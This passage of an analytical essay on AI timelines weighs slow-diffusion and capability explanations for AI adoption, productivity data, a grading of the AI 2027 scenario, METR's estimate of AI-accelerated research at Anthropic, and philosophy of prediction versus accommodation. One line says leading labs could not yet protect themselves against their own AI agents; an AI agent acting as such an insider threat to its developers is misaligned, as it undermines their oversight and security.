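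The first two causes are weaker for AI. A firm can rent a model without buying any hardware, and the internet already exists. Upgrades are also much easier than they were for factory owners, who had to rebuild. Epoch AI found that customers who pay for Anthropic's models by usage move almost entirely to the newest one within two months. Technologies in general have also been spreading faster. On Epoch AI's trend line, a new household technology took about 40 years to reach 70% of US homes in 1900 and about 17 years in 2000.

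The third cause still applies, and Goldman Sachs thinks firms are reorganising more slowly now than in the 1990s, although official statistics may miss some of the spending. The dates in the table are therefore a reasonable starting point for AI used as a tool, but they come from only one precedent. They would all be three years later if counted from the reliable coding agents of late 2025 instead of from ChatGPT.

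### What the productivity figures can detect

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. It grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

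The timing doesn't support crediting AI with the extra 0.7 points. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) puts growth at 2.7% for 2024, when far fewer firms used AI, so growth hasn't risen as AI has spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also think AI's effect has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI.

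Comparisons between industries suggest a slightly larger role for AI. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries using more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but that AI use explained little of the change in the national total. Syverson (2026) also found that productivity growth picked up more in sectors that had adopted more AI by 2025, but it wasn't clear that he could rule out chance.

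AI could be having a substantial effect that these figures can't isolate. Suppose workers used AI for 10% of their hours and it made those hours 25% more productive. Output per hour would rise by 2.5%, or about 0.6 points a year if the gain built up over the four years since ChatGPT's launch. That would match the peak effect of computers, but economists could detect it only if they knew how fast productivity would have grown without AI. Short-run figures are too noisy to help. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recently revised its estimate of productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

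Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. If a firm takes five of its 100 employees off their usual work to redesign how it operates, its output per worker might fall by 5%, while official statistics count little or none of the redesign as output. Flat productivity could therefore mean that AI isn't much use or that firms are preparing to use it. This makes the slow-diffusion view hard to refute before about 2030, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each year of weak productivity until then as further evidence for it.

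In a well-known bet, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon staked $400 on whether US productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year during the 2020s. Brynjolfsson, who bet that it would, would now win even if growth averaged only about 1% until the end of 2029. But much of his lead comes from growth that had little to do with AI, so a win would be weak evidence for his optimism about the technology.

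### Patel's objection

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a December 2025 essay that people use slow diffusion to explain away missing capabilities. If AI could do a person's job, he thinks, it would spread faster than human workers do. It could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes. Each new copy could start with everything that earlier copies had learned. Employers also take a risk with every human they hire, but once one copy of an AI had done the job well, they would know that the other copies could too.

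Firms are good at absorbing workers. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, and few had to redesign their business to do it. New employees fit themselves into the organisation by asking questions, picking up unwritten rules and learning from mistakes. Electric motors couldn't adapt this way, so factories had to change to suit them. Patel sees the need to reorganise around AI as a sign that AI is still a tool. He thinks the main thing it lacks is continual learning.

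His argument is strong against delays caused by reorganisation but weaker against other kinds. The law is clearer about who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake than when an AI does. Copies of an AI share its faults, so an error that one person would make once could happen in thousands of offices on the same day. Existing staff may also resist. In a survey by two firms that profit from AI adoption, 29% of knowledge workers admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Even a fully capable AI would face these obstacles, although competition from firms that had overcome them would put pressure on the rest.

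Patel draws a very different conclusion from slow adoption than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that current models could replace a typical office worker, and then learns that hardly any firms have cut jobs because of AI. Patel might say this was 5% likely if the models were good enough and 90% likely if they weren't, which would lower the forecaster's 10% to under 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor might put those probabilities at 70% and 90%, which would lower it only to 8%.

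Even on Patel's reading, slow adoption shows only that such an AI is not here yet, and it is little help in predicting when one will arrive. On his view, adoption could stay slow for years and then become very fast, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be gradual even after the capability exists.

### Checking the two accounts

The total number of firms using AI can't settle the dispute, because both sides expect it to be modest now. Their predictions differ more on which firms are ahead in adopting AI and how firms respond to better models.

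| | If diffusion is the obstacle | If capability is the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| By task | Firms hold back even where AI works well, if errors are costly or the work needs reorganising | Firms use AI wherever it works well |
| By regulation | Regulated industries are well behind | Regulated industries are behind only where their tasks are harder for AI |
| By age of firm | Young firms are ahead because they have less to reorganise | Young and old firms doing the same work are about level |
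| After a better model | Use changes gradually over years | Use jumps within months in newly possible tasks |

The data on tasks do little to distinguish the two accounts. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers most often use generative AI for writing, analysing documents and finding information. AI does these things well, and people can usually catch its mistakes before they do harm, so we would expect this pattern under either account. Two thirds of the firms using AI rely on it only to assist people, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. That fits Patel's claim that AI is still a tool, but Narayanan and Kapoor would expect it too.

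Regulation has slowed adoption less than a simple version of the slow-diffusion view predicts. About 30% of financial firms used AI at the end of 2025, far above the national average. Health care was also above average in October 2026, at 27.6%. But a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients, and regulators care mostly about diagnosis. Within health care, nursing and residential homes used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services. Much of the work in these homes is physical, so limits on what AI can do could explain the gap.

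The evidence on firm age favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms. Willison shows that firms with one to four employees, many of them probably new, used AI more than firms with five to nine (23.3% against 21.1%). New firms may be more common in fields where AI is useful, so a fairer test would compare young and old firms in the same field. The rate was 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, but firm size is a poor test because a large company has many more people who might use AI.

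The release of much better coding agents in early 2026 tests how firms respond to better models. Adoption rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April and by 4 points in the next 22. Some acceleration is normal early in an S-shaped curve. If the ratio of users to non-users had kept growing at its earlier pace, adoption would have reached 22.6% in September rather than 23.8%. The extra 1.2 points could be a response to better models, or could be noise, since measured adoption once fell by 1.4 points between consecutive surveys.

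Firms had also planned most of the growth in advance. Around the turn of the year, before the February models came out, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and the actual figure in July was almost exactly that. So the new models don't seem to have led many additional firms to start using AI.

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled between January and August 2026, while the share of firms using AI rose by only about a quarter. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that firms new to AI adopt it slowly, and Patel seems to be right that existing users quickly spend more once it can do more for them. The share of firms using AI is therefore a poor guide to what the newest models can do.

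### First adopters and last adopters

The timing of AI's effects also depends on how many people or organisations must adopt it to produce them. Cotra told Narayanan that they were "almost flipping between existential and universal quantifiers", logicians' terms for "at least one" and "all". AI can't replace every job until even the most cautious hospitals, courts and law firms accept it. But a single person or organisation is enough for a dangerous use, and people with harmful aims won't wait for a regulator's approval.

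The first organisation to adopt a use of AI can do so many years before the average one. Suppose each of 1,000 organisations has a 5% chance per year of adopting it. The first will almost certainly adopt it within a year, half will have adopted it after about 13.5 years, and the last will probably take more than 140. Real organisations copy and compete with one another, so the last would take far less time than that, but the average adoption date would still be a very poor guide to the first.

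Narayanan agreed that the world would face massive risks long before it was fully automated. He thought some, such as engineered pandemics, were already serious without AI, and that it was unclear how much AI added to them. He also predicted that the effect on people outside AI companies would be gradual, whatever happened inside them. But if companies applied AI mostly to making better AI, as Cotra feared, the transition could take only a few years and seem sudden to everyone outside.

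Only a handful of laboratories build the leading AI models, so AI could transform AI research with very few adopters, and national statistics would barely register the change. A laboratory with 5,000 employees has about one in 30,000 US workers. If each of them produced three times as much, and their work counted the same as anyone else's, national productivity would rise by less than 0.01%. The Census Bureau would still count the laboratory as one firm using AI.

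Adoption figures should therefore strongly affect forecasts of economic transformation. If the ratio of users to non-users keeps growing at the rate it did from November 2025 to October 2026, half of US firms will use AI by early 2029 and 90% by the middle of 2033. Those dates are for any use at all, and deep use would come later. A forecaster who expected AI to produce 10% annual economic growth by 2028 should now consider that much less likely, unless they also expect Patel's true substitute for a worker to arrive before then.

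The same figures should barely change a forecast for automated AI research. A quarter of firms using AI and productivity growth of about 2% are almost as likely if laboratories are two years from automating their research as if they are fifteen years away. Slow adoption would matter more if laboratories depended on lessons from outside users, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or if weak demand cut funding for computing power. In both cases AI progress itself should slow, and forecasters can measure that directly without waiting for national statistics.

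## Checking AI 2027 against what happened

Dated predictions of events inside an AI laboratory can give forecasters information that national statistics miss. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes such predictions about a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. Its story begins in April 2025, the month it was published, and reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027.

Readers can now check the early chapters of AI 2027. In mid-2025 agents are still unreliable, but they score 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August. Late that year OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times as much computation as GPT-4. By early 2026 its researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster than they could without AI. During 2026 its revenue run rate reaches $55 billion and investors value it at $2.5 trillion. The public also starts to care more about AI that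 year, and the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder. From then on AI speeds up its own development until human researchers can't keep up.

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

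*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, and a scenario written that way tends to run early. Suppose a project has five stages, and each has a 70% chance of taking four months and a 30% chance of taking a year. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every stage will have the project finished in 20 months, but the chance that no stage runs late is only 17%. The most likely total, which is also the median, is 28 months, with one slow stage. The real project would then go at about 71% of the scenario's speed, even though the writer had judged every stage correctly. So some lag behind *AI 2027* was to be expected.

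### How the authors graded it

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project reviewed its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress", which is how fast the real figure has moved since April 2025 compared with how fast it moves in the scenario. A pace of 100% means the two are moving equally fast, while 75% means that four months of real time bring three months of scenario progress.

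When the scenario is only a few months old, a single release can change the measured pace a lot, as SWE-bench shows. In August 2025, the pseudonymous tdko noted in *tdko's shortform* that the best score had risen from about 64% when the scenario came out to 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month. Models had therefore made 11 of the 21 points of predicted progress, a pace of 52%. But *Checking in on AI-2027* found that models had essentially met all the August targets by the end of September. They had made five months of predicted progress in six months, a pace of 83%.

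The overall pace also depends on how the individual predictions are combined. The mean across all predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. When the group first combined predictions of the same kind and then combined the categories, it got 58 to 66%, and its headline figure of about 65% comes from this second method. The results differ because a category with many predictions dominates a simple average. For example, if five benchmarks were at 90%, revenue and valuation averaged 80%, and research uplift was at 17%, the simple average would be 78%, but the average of the three categories would be 62%.

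The last two of those figures are real. Research uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up the improvement of AI software, and the group put its pace at 17%. In comments on a post by Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that the figure was so low because they had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025 but measured progress from the original, higher estimate. They wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, as the AI Futures Project also explained to a reader.

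Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2x to 1.5x, while actual uplift rose from 1.0x to 1.25x. Measured from the scenario's starting point, actual uplift has covered 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%. Measured from its own starting point, it has covered 0.25, or 83%. Kokotajlo's description is much closer to the second, with the real line about as steep as the predicted one but lower. Both numbers matter to a forecaster, because the second describes the recent rate of progress and the first shows that AI was giving researchers much less help than the authors had believed.

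By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70 to 90%, depending on which metrics they included and how they combined them. They had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, left out the computing budget of China's largest AI company for lack of data, and graded research uplift inside companies separately from uplift with public models. Some of the rise from 65% could come from these changes rather than from faster progress.

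### Products did better than the rest

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The next table separates the evidence by kind.

| Kind of evidence | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 75% during August, about on target a month later |
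| Computing power | China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026 | The authors still found 12% reasonable in August 2026 |
| Revenue | The leading company's run rate reaches $55 billion in 2026 | Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October |
| Valuation | $1 trillion in April 2026, $3 trillion in December | About $1 trillion in the spring, $1.5 trillion when Anthropic sold shares in November |
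| Public attention | Rises | Flat in the survey the authors had chosen |
| China | The government merges AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Research uplift | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026 | Pace of 17% in the early 2026 grading |

The 80% in the first grading understated revenue because it averaged revenue, which was already ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which was at 44%. Lifland pointed out in the spring that valuations had caught up, but Anthropic's valuation in November was again well below the scenario's path.

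For most of the scenario's first year, AI companies sold more than AI 2027 predicted but got less help from AI in their own research. This weakens the case for using revenue to measure how close the research feedback loop is. Second Thoughts also argues that revenue, though enormous for such a young technology, was far lower than one would expect from AI as capable as the benchmark scores implied. On that reading, high revenue and high scores support each other less than their places in the table suggest.

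The group called its prediction about public attention its biggest error. It felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey. In a later discussion, the group accepted that outsiders should trust the survey over the group's impressions. But it suggested that it should perhaps not have tracked public attention at all, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people worry about it. That reason is sensible, but it would have been more convincing before the result was known, because removing a failed prediction raises the average pace and makes the forecast date earlier.

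AI 2027 has Chinese models about six months behind OpenBrain's, and on the ECI the real gap was about four months. The authors suspected that the index understated the gap, because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview. AI 2027 was too optimistic about security. In the scenario, OpenBrain can protect itself against disgruntled employees and the best criminal hackers by mid-2026, while Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't yet protect themselves against their own agents.

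### From a pace to a date

Kokotajlo uses the grading as a forecasting method. He writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If so, he estimates their speed relative to the scenario and adjusts the later dates. He gets an Automated Coder in mid-2027 if events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, and in early 2028 if they move at 60%.

Both dates fit a simple formula if the scenario has an Automated Coder about 20 months after it starts, in December 2026, shortly before its superhuman coder:

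date = April 2025 + 20 months ÷ pace

Dividing 20 by 0.75 gives 26.7 months, which is June 2027. Dividing it by 0.6 gives 33.3 months, which is January 2028.

The formula assumes that whatever slowed the first part of the scenario will slow the rest by the same proportion. A forecaster could instead assume that the delay so far was a one-off. By August 2026 the scenario was 16 months old. At a pace of 75%, events had covered 12 months of it and were four months behind. A one-off delay would add those four months to every later date.

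| Pace up to August 2026 | Automated Coder if the path stretches evenly | Automated Coder if the delay is a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | January 2028 | June 2027 |
| 75% | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| 90% | February 2027 | January 2027 |

Kokotajlo and the others disagreed in 2023 over the same choice between multiplying and adding, but this time he multiplies. Neither rule accounts for compounding delays. If AI speeds up early research less than predicted, the next model comes later and is weaker, so the lag could grow faster than multiplying implies. Forecasts of what happens after an Automated Coder should therefore give more weight to the low uplift figure than to the other misses.

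Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on the method very little. Kokotajlo moved his forecast for Automated Coder earlier by one month because of it. In the same update, Lifland's median was January 2030, two and a half years later than the 75% pace implies.

### Predictions that both sides made

*Checking in on AI-2027* concluded that it was wrong to dismiss the scenario when its early predictions had held up so well, but acknowledged that these were the easiest to verify. A reader of Second Thoughts made the better point that *AI 2027* tells two stories. The first, in which AI improves more or less normally until early 2027, can come true without the second, in which AI then takes over most office work very quickly.

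Narayanan and Kapoor also expected coding tools to get better and AI companies to earn more. Suppose a forecaster gives the scenario's feedback loop a 20% chance. If better coding tools and rising revenue were 90% likely with the loop and 75% likely without it, seeing both should raise that chance to only 23%. Suppose instead that a clear speed-up in research due to AI was 40% likely by late 2026 with the loop and 10% likely without it. Seeing that speed-up alone would raise the 20% to 50%.

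Benchmarks have the same weakness, because two forecasters can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Lifland's disagreement with Mechanize, a start-up that Erdil co-founded. Even perfect benchmark forecasts would do little to resolve a disagreement like that. Epoch AI did find, however, that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores.

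Second Thoughts originally said that the two kinds of forecast don't diverge until AI is close to human level in all areas. Lifland objected that plenty of evidence should separate them before then, though people would have to look for it and interpret it carefully. The sentence now says that they don't diverge "much". Lifland's objection seems right, because the two kinds of forecast already differ on how much AI speeds up research and how well benchmark scores carry over to ordinary work.

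The evidence on ordinary work has gone against the scenario so far. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* looks at the length of real tasks that OpenAI's internal models could complete with 80% success. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than the scenario's time horizons, so the gap was widening. The article doesn't have comparable data from Anthropic, the source of the most striking evidence in the scenario's favor.

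### The disputed speed-up in research

In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. This prediction had done worst in early 2026 and was now doing best. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, and the group gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all cognitive work before 2028.

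This is much better evidence for the feedback loop than revenue is, because far fewer people expected it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop) reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x that year. The strength of this evidence depends on how reliable the measurement is.

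METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. A figure of 1.1 would mean that progress had hardly accelerated, so AI could have caused little acceleration.

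The share due to AI is even harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this made METR's work harder to check but thought the redacted details could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who now works at METR, told readers the debate most needed more and better concrete evidence.

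Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* traces an earlier acceleration to the period when companies introduced reasoning models, used more reinforcement learning and let models think for longer. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the new acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks computing power for experiments probably explains a good part of it. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with them on reflection. If he is right, Anthropic may have sped up partly by buying chips, which it can't keep doing indefinitely.

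Tadepalli's other objection is to the scenario's last step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything else. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may automate AI research but doubt that this last step would be quick, because AI would still need data from other fields. METR looked only at AI research, so its report gives these people no reason to change their minds about the last step. The group's 35 to 65% for the end of 2027 relies on that step being quick, and nothing in the scenario's record so far tests whether it will be.

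The November estimate also complicates the pace calculation. If the world was five months ahead after 19 months, it had covered 24 months of the scenario, a pace of 126%. The formula would then put Automated Coder in the summer of 2026. Anthropic may have been close by the autumn, since staff using its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But neither METR nor Anthropic has announced that the company has passed the milestone. The research speed-up and the coding milestone seem to be arriving in a different order, or with a different gap between them, than in the scenario. If so, no single pace can describe progress through it.

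### Why write a scenario in such detail?

A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have an 11% chance of all being right. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks it is useful to work through a specific hypothesis even when it is unlikely. The foreword to *AI 2027* also criticizes vagueness and promises prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

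Kokotajlo's record gives this defence some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes his 2021 scenario as almost entirely right about the following years. It also lists some errors. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years sooner than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected didn't come. The praise comes from Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and people are more likely to remember a 2021 scenario that worked. Still, nobody could have listed such errors in a forecast that said only that AI would become more important.

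The detail in AI 2027 is most useful when someone who disagrees makes equally definite predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written by a sceptic, predicts among other things that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. METR's estimate is already some evidence against that prediction, although a defender could reply that people were still directing the research. A numerical prediction would leave less room for argument. For example, the sceptic could predict that by the end of 2027 no laboratory will have kept up twice its historical pace for a full year, on a measure that outsiders can check.

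## Fitting a timelines model and testing it

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the predictions in *AI 2027* before their outcomes could be known. Most timelines models are instead supported by their fit to past data. A forecaster chooses a curve and adjusts it until it matches the data. This match is weak evidence for the curve, because the forecaster would have kept adjusting until something matched.

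A model's parameters are the numbers that a forecaster adjusts, such as a growth rate. Data used to set them can't fully count as evidence for the model, but philosophers disagree about how much they count. Philosophers call a theory's fit with evidence that its builder used "accommodation", and many call its fit with other evidence "prediction", even if that evidence was already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory couldn't predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

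### A held-out test on revenue

Epoch AI's figures for the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic make a simple example. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster assumed that revenue grows by a constant factor g each year, and set g from the first and last figures:

g = (30 / 2.1)^(1/2) ≈ 3.8

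At that rate, the total would grow from $30 billion to about $68 billion by the middle of August. The actual figure was $105 billion, 54% higher. The forecaster hadn't used the August figure to set g, so it is held-out evidence against the model.

The forecaster can now refit the curve using the average growth rate from the start of 2024 to August 2026, which was about 4.5x a year. Continuing from $105 billion at that rate gives about $145 billion for the end of October, while the old curve gives $91 billion. The actual total was about $131 billion, so refitting improved the forecast. But the forecaster chose the new curve to match the August figure, so that match doesn't count as a successful prediction for constant growth. The model's record is a large miss in August and an October forecast that was about 11% too high.

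The importance of the miss depends on how much error the forecaster expected. Suppose a rival forecaster had assumed that growth was speeding up, because the yearly growth factor had risen by about half between 2024 and 2025. Continuing that acceleration gives about $94 billion for August. If both forecasters expected to be off by a factor of about 1.3, with bell-shaped errors on a logarithmic scale, the August figure was 3.6 times as likely on the rival's model. If they expected to be off by a factor of 1.5, it was only 1.7 times as likely. Someone who chooses the error margin after seeing the result can therefore make the miss look serious or trivial. The rival's forecast for October was also about $145 billion, so the later figure does not support the idea that growth would keep accelerating.

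### Overfitting

A curve with four adjustable numbers can pass exactly through all four revenue figures, including August's. But it gives about $175 billion for the end of October, which is a third too high, and $1.6 trillion for August 2027. The refitted constant-growth curve misses two of the four figures by about 40%, yet its October forecast was much better.

The more flexible curve overfits. Revenue figures contain accidents, such as the date on which a company happened to report or a contract signed a month early. A curve that matches every figure also fits these accidents and carries them into its forecasts. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to known data, is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. One common guard is Akaike's criterion, which scores a model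 by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting version gives to the data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it raises that logarithm by more than one.

Readers can seldom find out how many curves a forecaster tried before publishing one. They value predictions because the forecaster can't have tuned the curve to data that didn't exist yet.

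Successful predictions can also be evidence about the person who made them. In a thought experiment by Patrick Maher, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another person predicts all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The second person's guess for the last toss seems far more trustworthy, because luck is very unlikely to explain 99 correct predictions, so the person must have some reliable method. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario supports his later forecasts for the same reason, though much less strongly. If a thousand people each call ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right by luck, and that is the person others will remember.

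### Support for a version and support for the idea behind it

In *Theory-Confirmation and History* (2006), the philosopher of science John Worrall distinguishes a general theory from the specific version that a scientist gets by filling in its free parameters. His main example is the wave theory of light, which doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the spacing of the bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. For anyone who already accepts the wave theory, the bands are conclusive evidence for that wavelength, but they give no reason to accept the theory itself.

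Similarly, if growth is constant, the revenue figures up to January 2026 are strong evidence that the rate was about 3.8x rather than 2x, but on Worrall's account they are no evidence that growth is constant.

Evidence can support a general theory in two ways. First, a version of the theory fitted to one set of data can correctly predict another. Astronomers used oddities in the orbit of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet should be, and finding Neptune there supported Newton's whole theory. Second, a result can follow from the general theory with hardly any special assumptions. Mars sometimes seems to move backwards across the sky. Ptolemy's followers had to add an extra circle of the right size to its orbit to explain this, whereas Copernicus could explain it by the Earth overtaking Mars.

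It doesn't matter in either case when the evidence was discovered. Mercury's orbit supports Einstein's general theory of relativity, even though astronomers had known its details for decades, because Einstein didn't use them to build the theory. Forecasters can therefore test a model built on benchmark scores against old revenue figures or staff surveys, without waiting years for new ones. But they have to be honest about what they used, because someone who has followed AI news closely knows roughly what the old figures were and may have rejected several models that would have contradicted them.

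### The case for using data twice

Climate scientists face a similar problem. They know little about how strongly particles in the air cool the planet, so they choose the value that makes their models match past temperatures. Many of them say that those temperatures can't then increase confidence in the models. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) argue that by Bayes' rule the temperatures often can.

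In their analysis, a general model is a family of specific versions, one for each setting of its parameters. The probability that the model gives to the evidence E is an average over the versions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand:

P(E given model) = sum over versions of P(E given version) × P(version given model)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one theory of AI revenue allows yearly growth of 3x, 4x, 5x or 6x, and that the observed figures would have probabilities of 20%, 40%, 20% and 6% at those rates. If the four rates were equally plausible beforehand, the average probability is 21.5%. A second theory, in which AI is a more ordinary industry, allows growth of 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x or 3x. The probabilities are then 0%, 0%, 2% and 20%, which average 5.5% if these rates were also equally plausible. The best-fitting rate in the first theory is 4x, and the figures favour the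 first theory over the second by a factor of 3.9. The forecaster has used the same data to estimate a growth rate and to compare the two theories, but has counted it only once.

The same calculation penalises a theory that allows almost anything. Suppose a third account allows 40 equally plausible rates, including all of those above, and the figures would be practically impossible under the extra ones. Its average is only 2.2%, even though it includes the best-fitting rate.

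This conflicts with Worrall's claim that data used to fix a parameter don't support the general theory. When such data seem to support it, he says, the theorist needed only some of them to set the parameter, and the rest provided the test. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way can throw away useful information. I think they are right about the revenue example, but their argument depends on each side having fixed its range of plausible rates before seeing the figures. If supporters of the second account can add 4x to their list afterward, the figures no longer count much against them. Forecasters rarely write such ranges down, and when they don't, Worrall's stricter rule is safer.

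Both sides agree that nobody may count the same evidence twice at full strength. Steele and Werndl describe a detective who names a rich lady as the most likely murderer because of an earring found at the scene. He would be wrong to then treat the earring as further proof of her guilt. A forecaster who counted the revenue figures twice in this way would turn a likelihood ratio of 3.9 into one of 15. The mistake is easy to make when impressions go into a model as parameters, as Kokotajlo's impression of Claude Opus 4.6 did. His model's earlier date already reflected that impression, so adjusting the date again for the same impression would count it twice.

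In *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, Steele and Werndl (2016) give more weight to the usual suspicion of double use than they did in earlier work. They find that part of this suspicion still applies to cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the data and scores it on the rest. Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2021) points out that someone who fits a theory to existing data has less reason to have tampered with the data. People who grade their own predictions, by contrast, have a reason to interpret the results in their own favor.

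### Bio Anchors in retrospect

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, usually called Bio Anchors, was for some years the best-known timelines model. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much, given trends in computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her median estimate was around 2050.

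Later events have tested the trends in Cotra's report. Scott Alexander reviewed it and concluded that most of its inputs were roughly right, but that its estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, and she rounded its figure down. Alexander thinks her forecast date would still have been much too late if she had rounded up.

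An invented example shows how one slow input can do this. Suppose transformative AI needs 100 million times as much effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) as today's models. If companies triple their computing power every year and algorithms improve by 1.3x a year, the wait is about 13.5 years. If algorithms improve by 3x a year instead, the wait is a little over eight years.

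Nothing so far has tested the biological comparison itself. A test would require AI to become transformative at some amount of computation, or to fail to do so at an amount the report considered ample. In Worrall's terms, a forecaster who puts the faster figure for algorithms into Bio Anchors improves the model but gains no new reason to believe in the anchors. The resulting earlier date isn't a success for the original forecast either. A model by Tom Davidson changed in a similar way. According to the AI Futures Project, correcting an error in some of the key parameters moved the model's median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

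One of Alexander's readers doubted that the algorithm figure was to blame. The reader suspected that if Cotra had used a higher one, social pressure would have led her to change something else until the date sounded respectable again. Alexander replied that she'd had little freedom, because there was only one study to use and the other inputs were sound. The reader pointed to a later post in which Cotra shortened her timeline, before ChatGPT came out. The post listed about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the figure for algorithms, so a reasonable version of the report could have given an earlier date from the start. Cotra wrote that most of the changes came "from thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than from events.

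The reader admitted that a theory about social pressure is very hard to disprove, and Alexander said that investigating it had made him believe it less. But the exchange shows that the model had enough adjustable parts to support quite different dates. Its estimate of 2050 was therefore weaker evidence than the hundreds of pages of calculation made it seem.

### titotal and the AI 2027 curve

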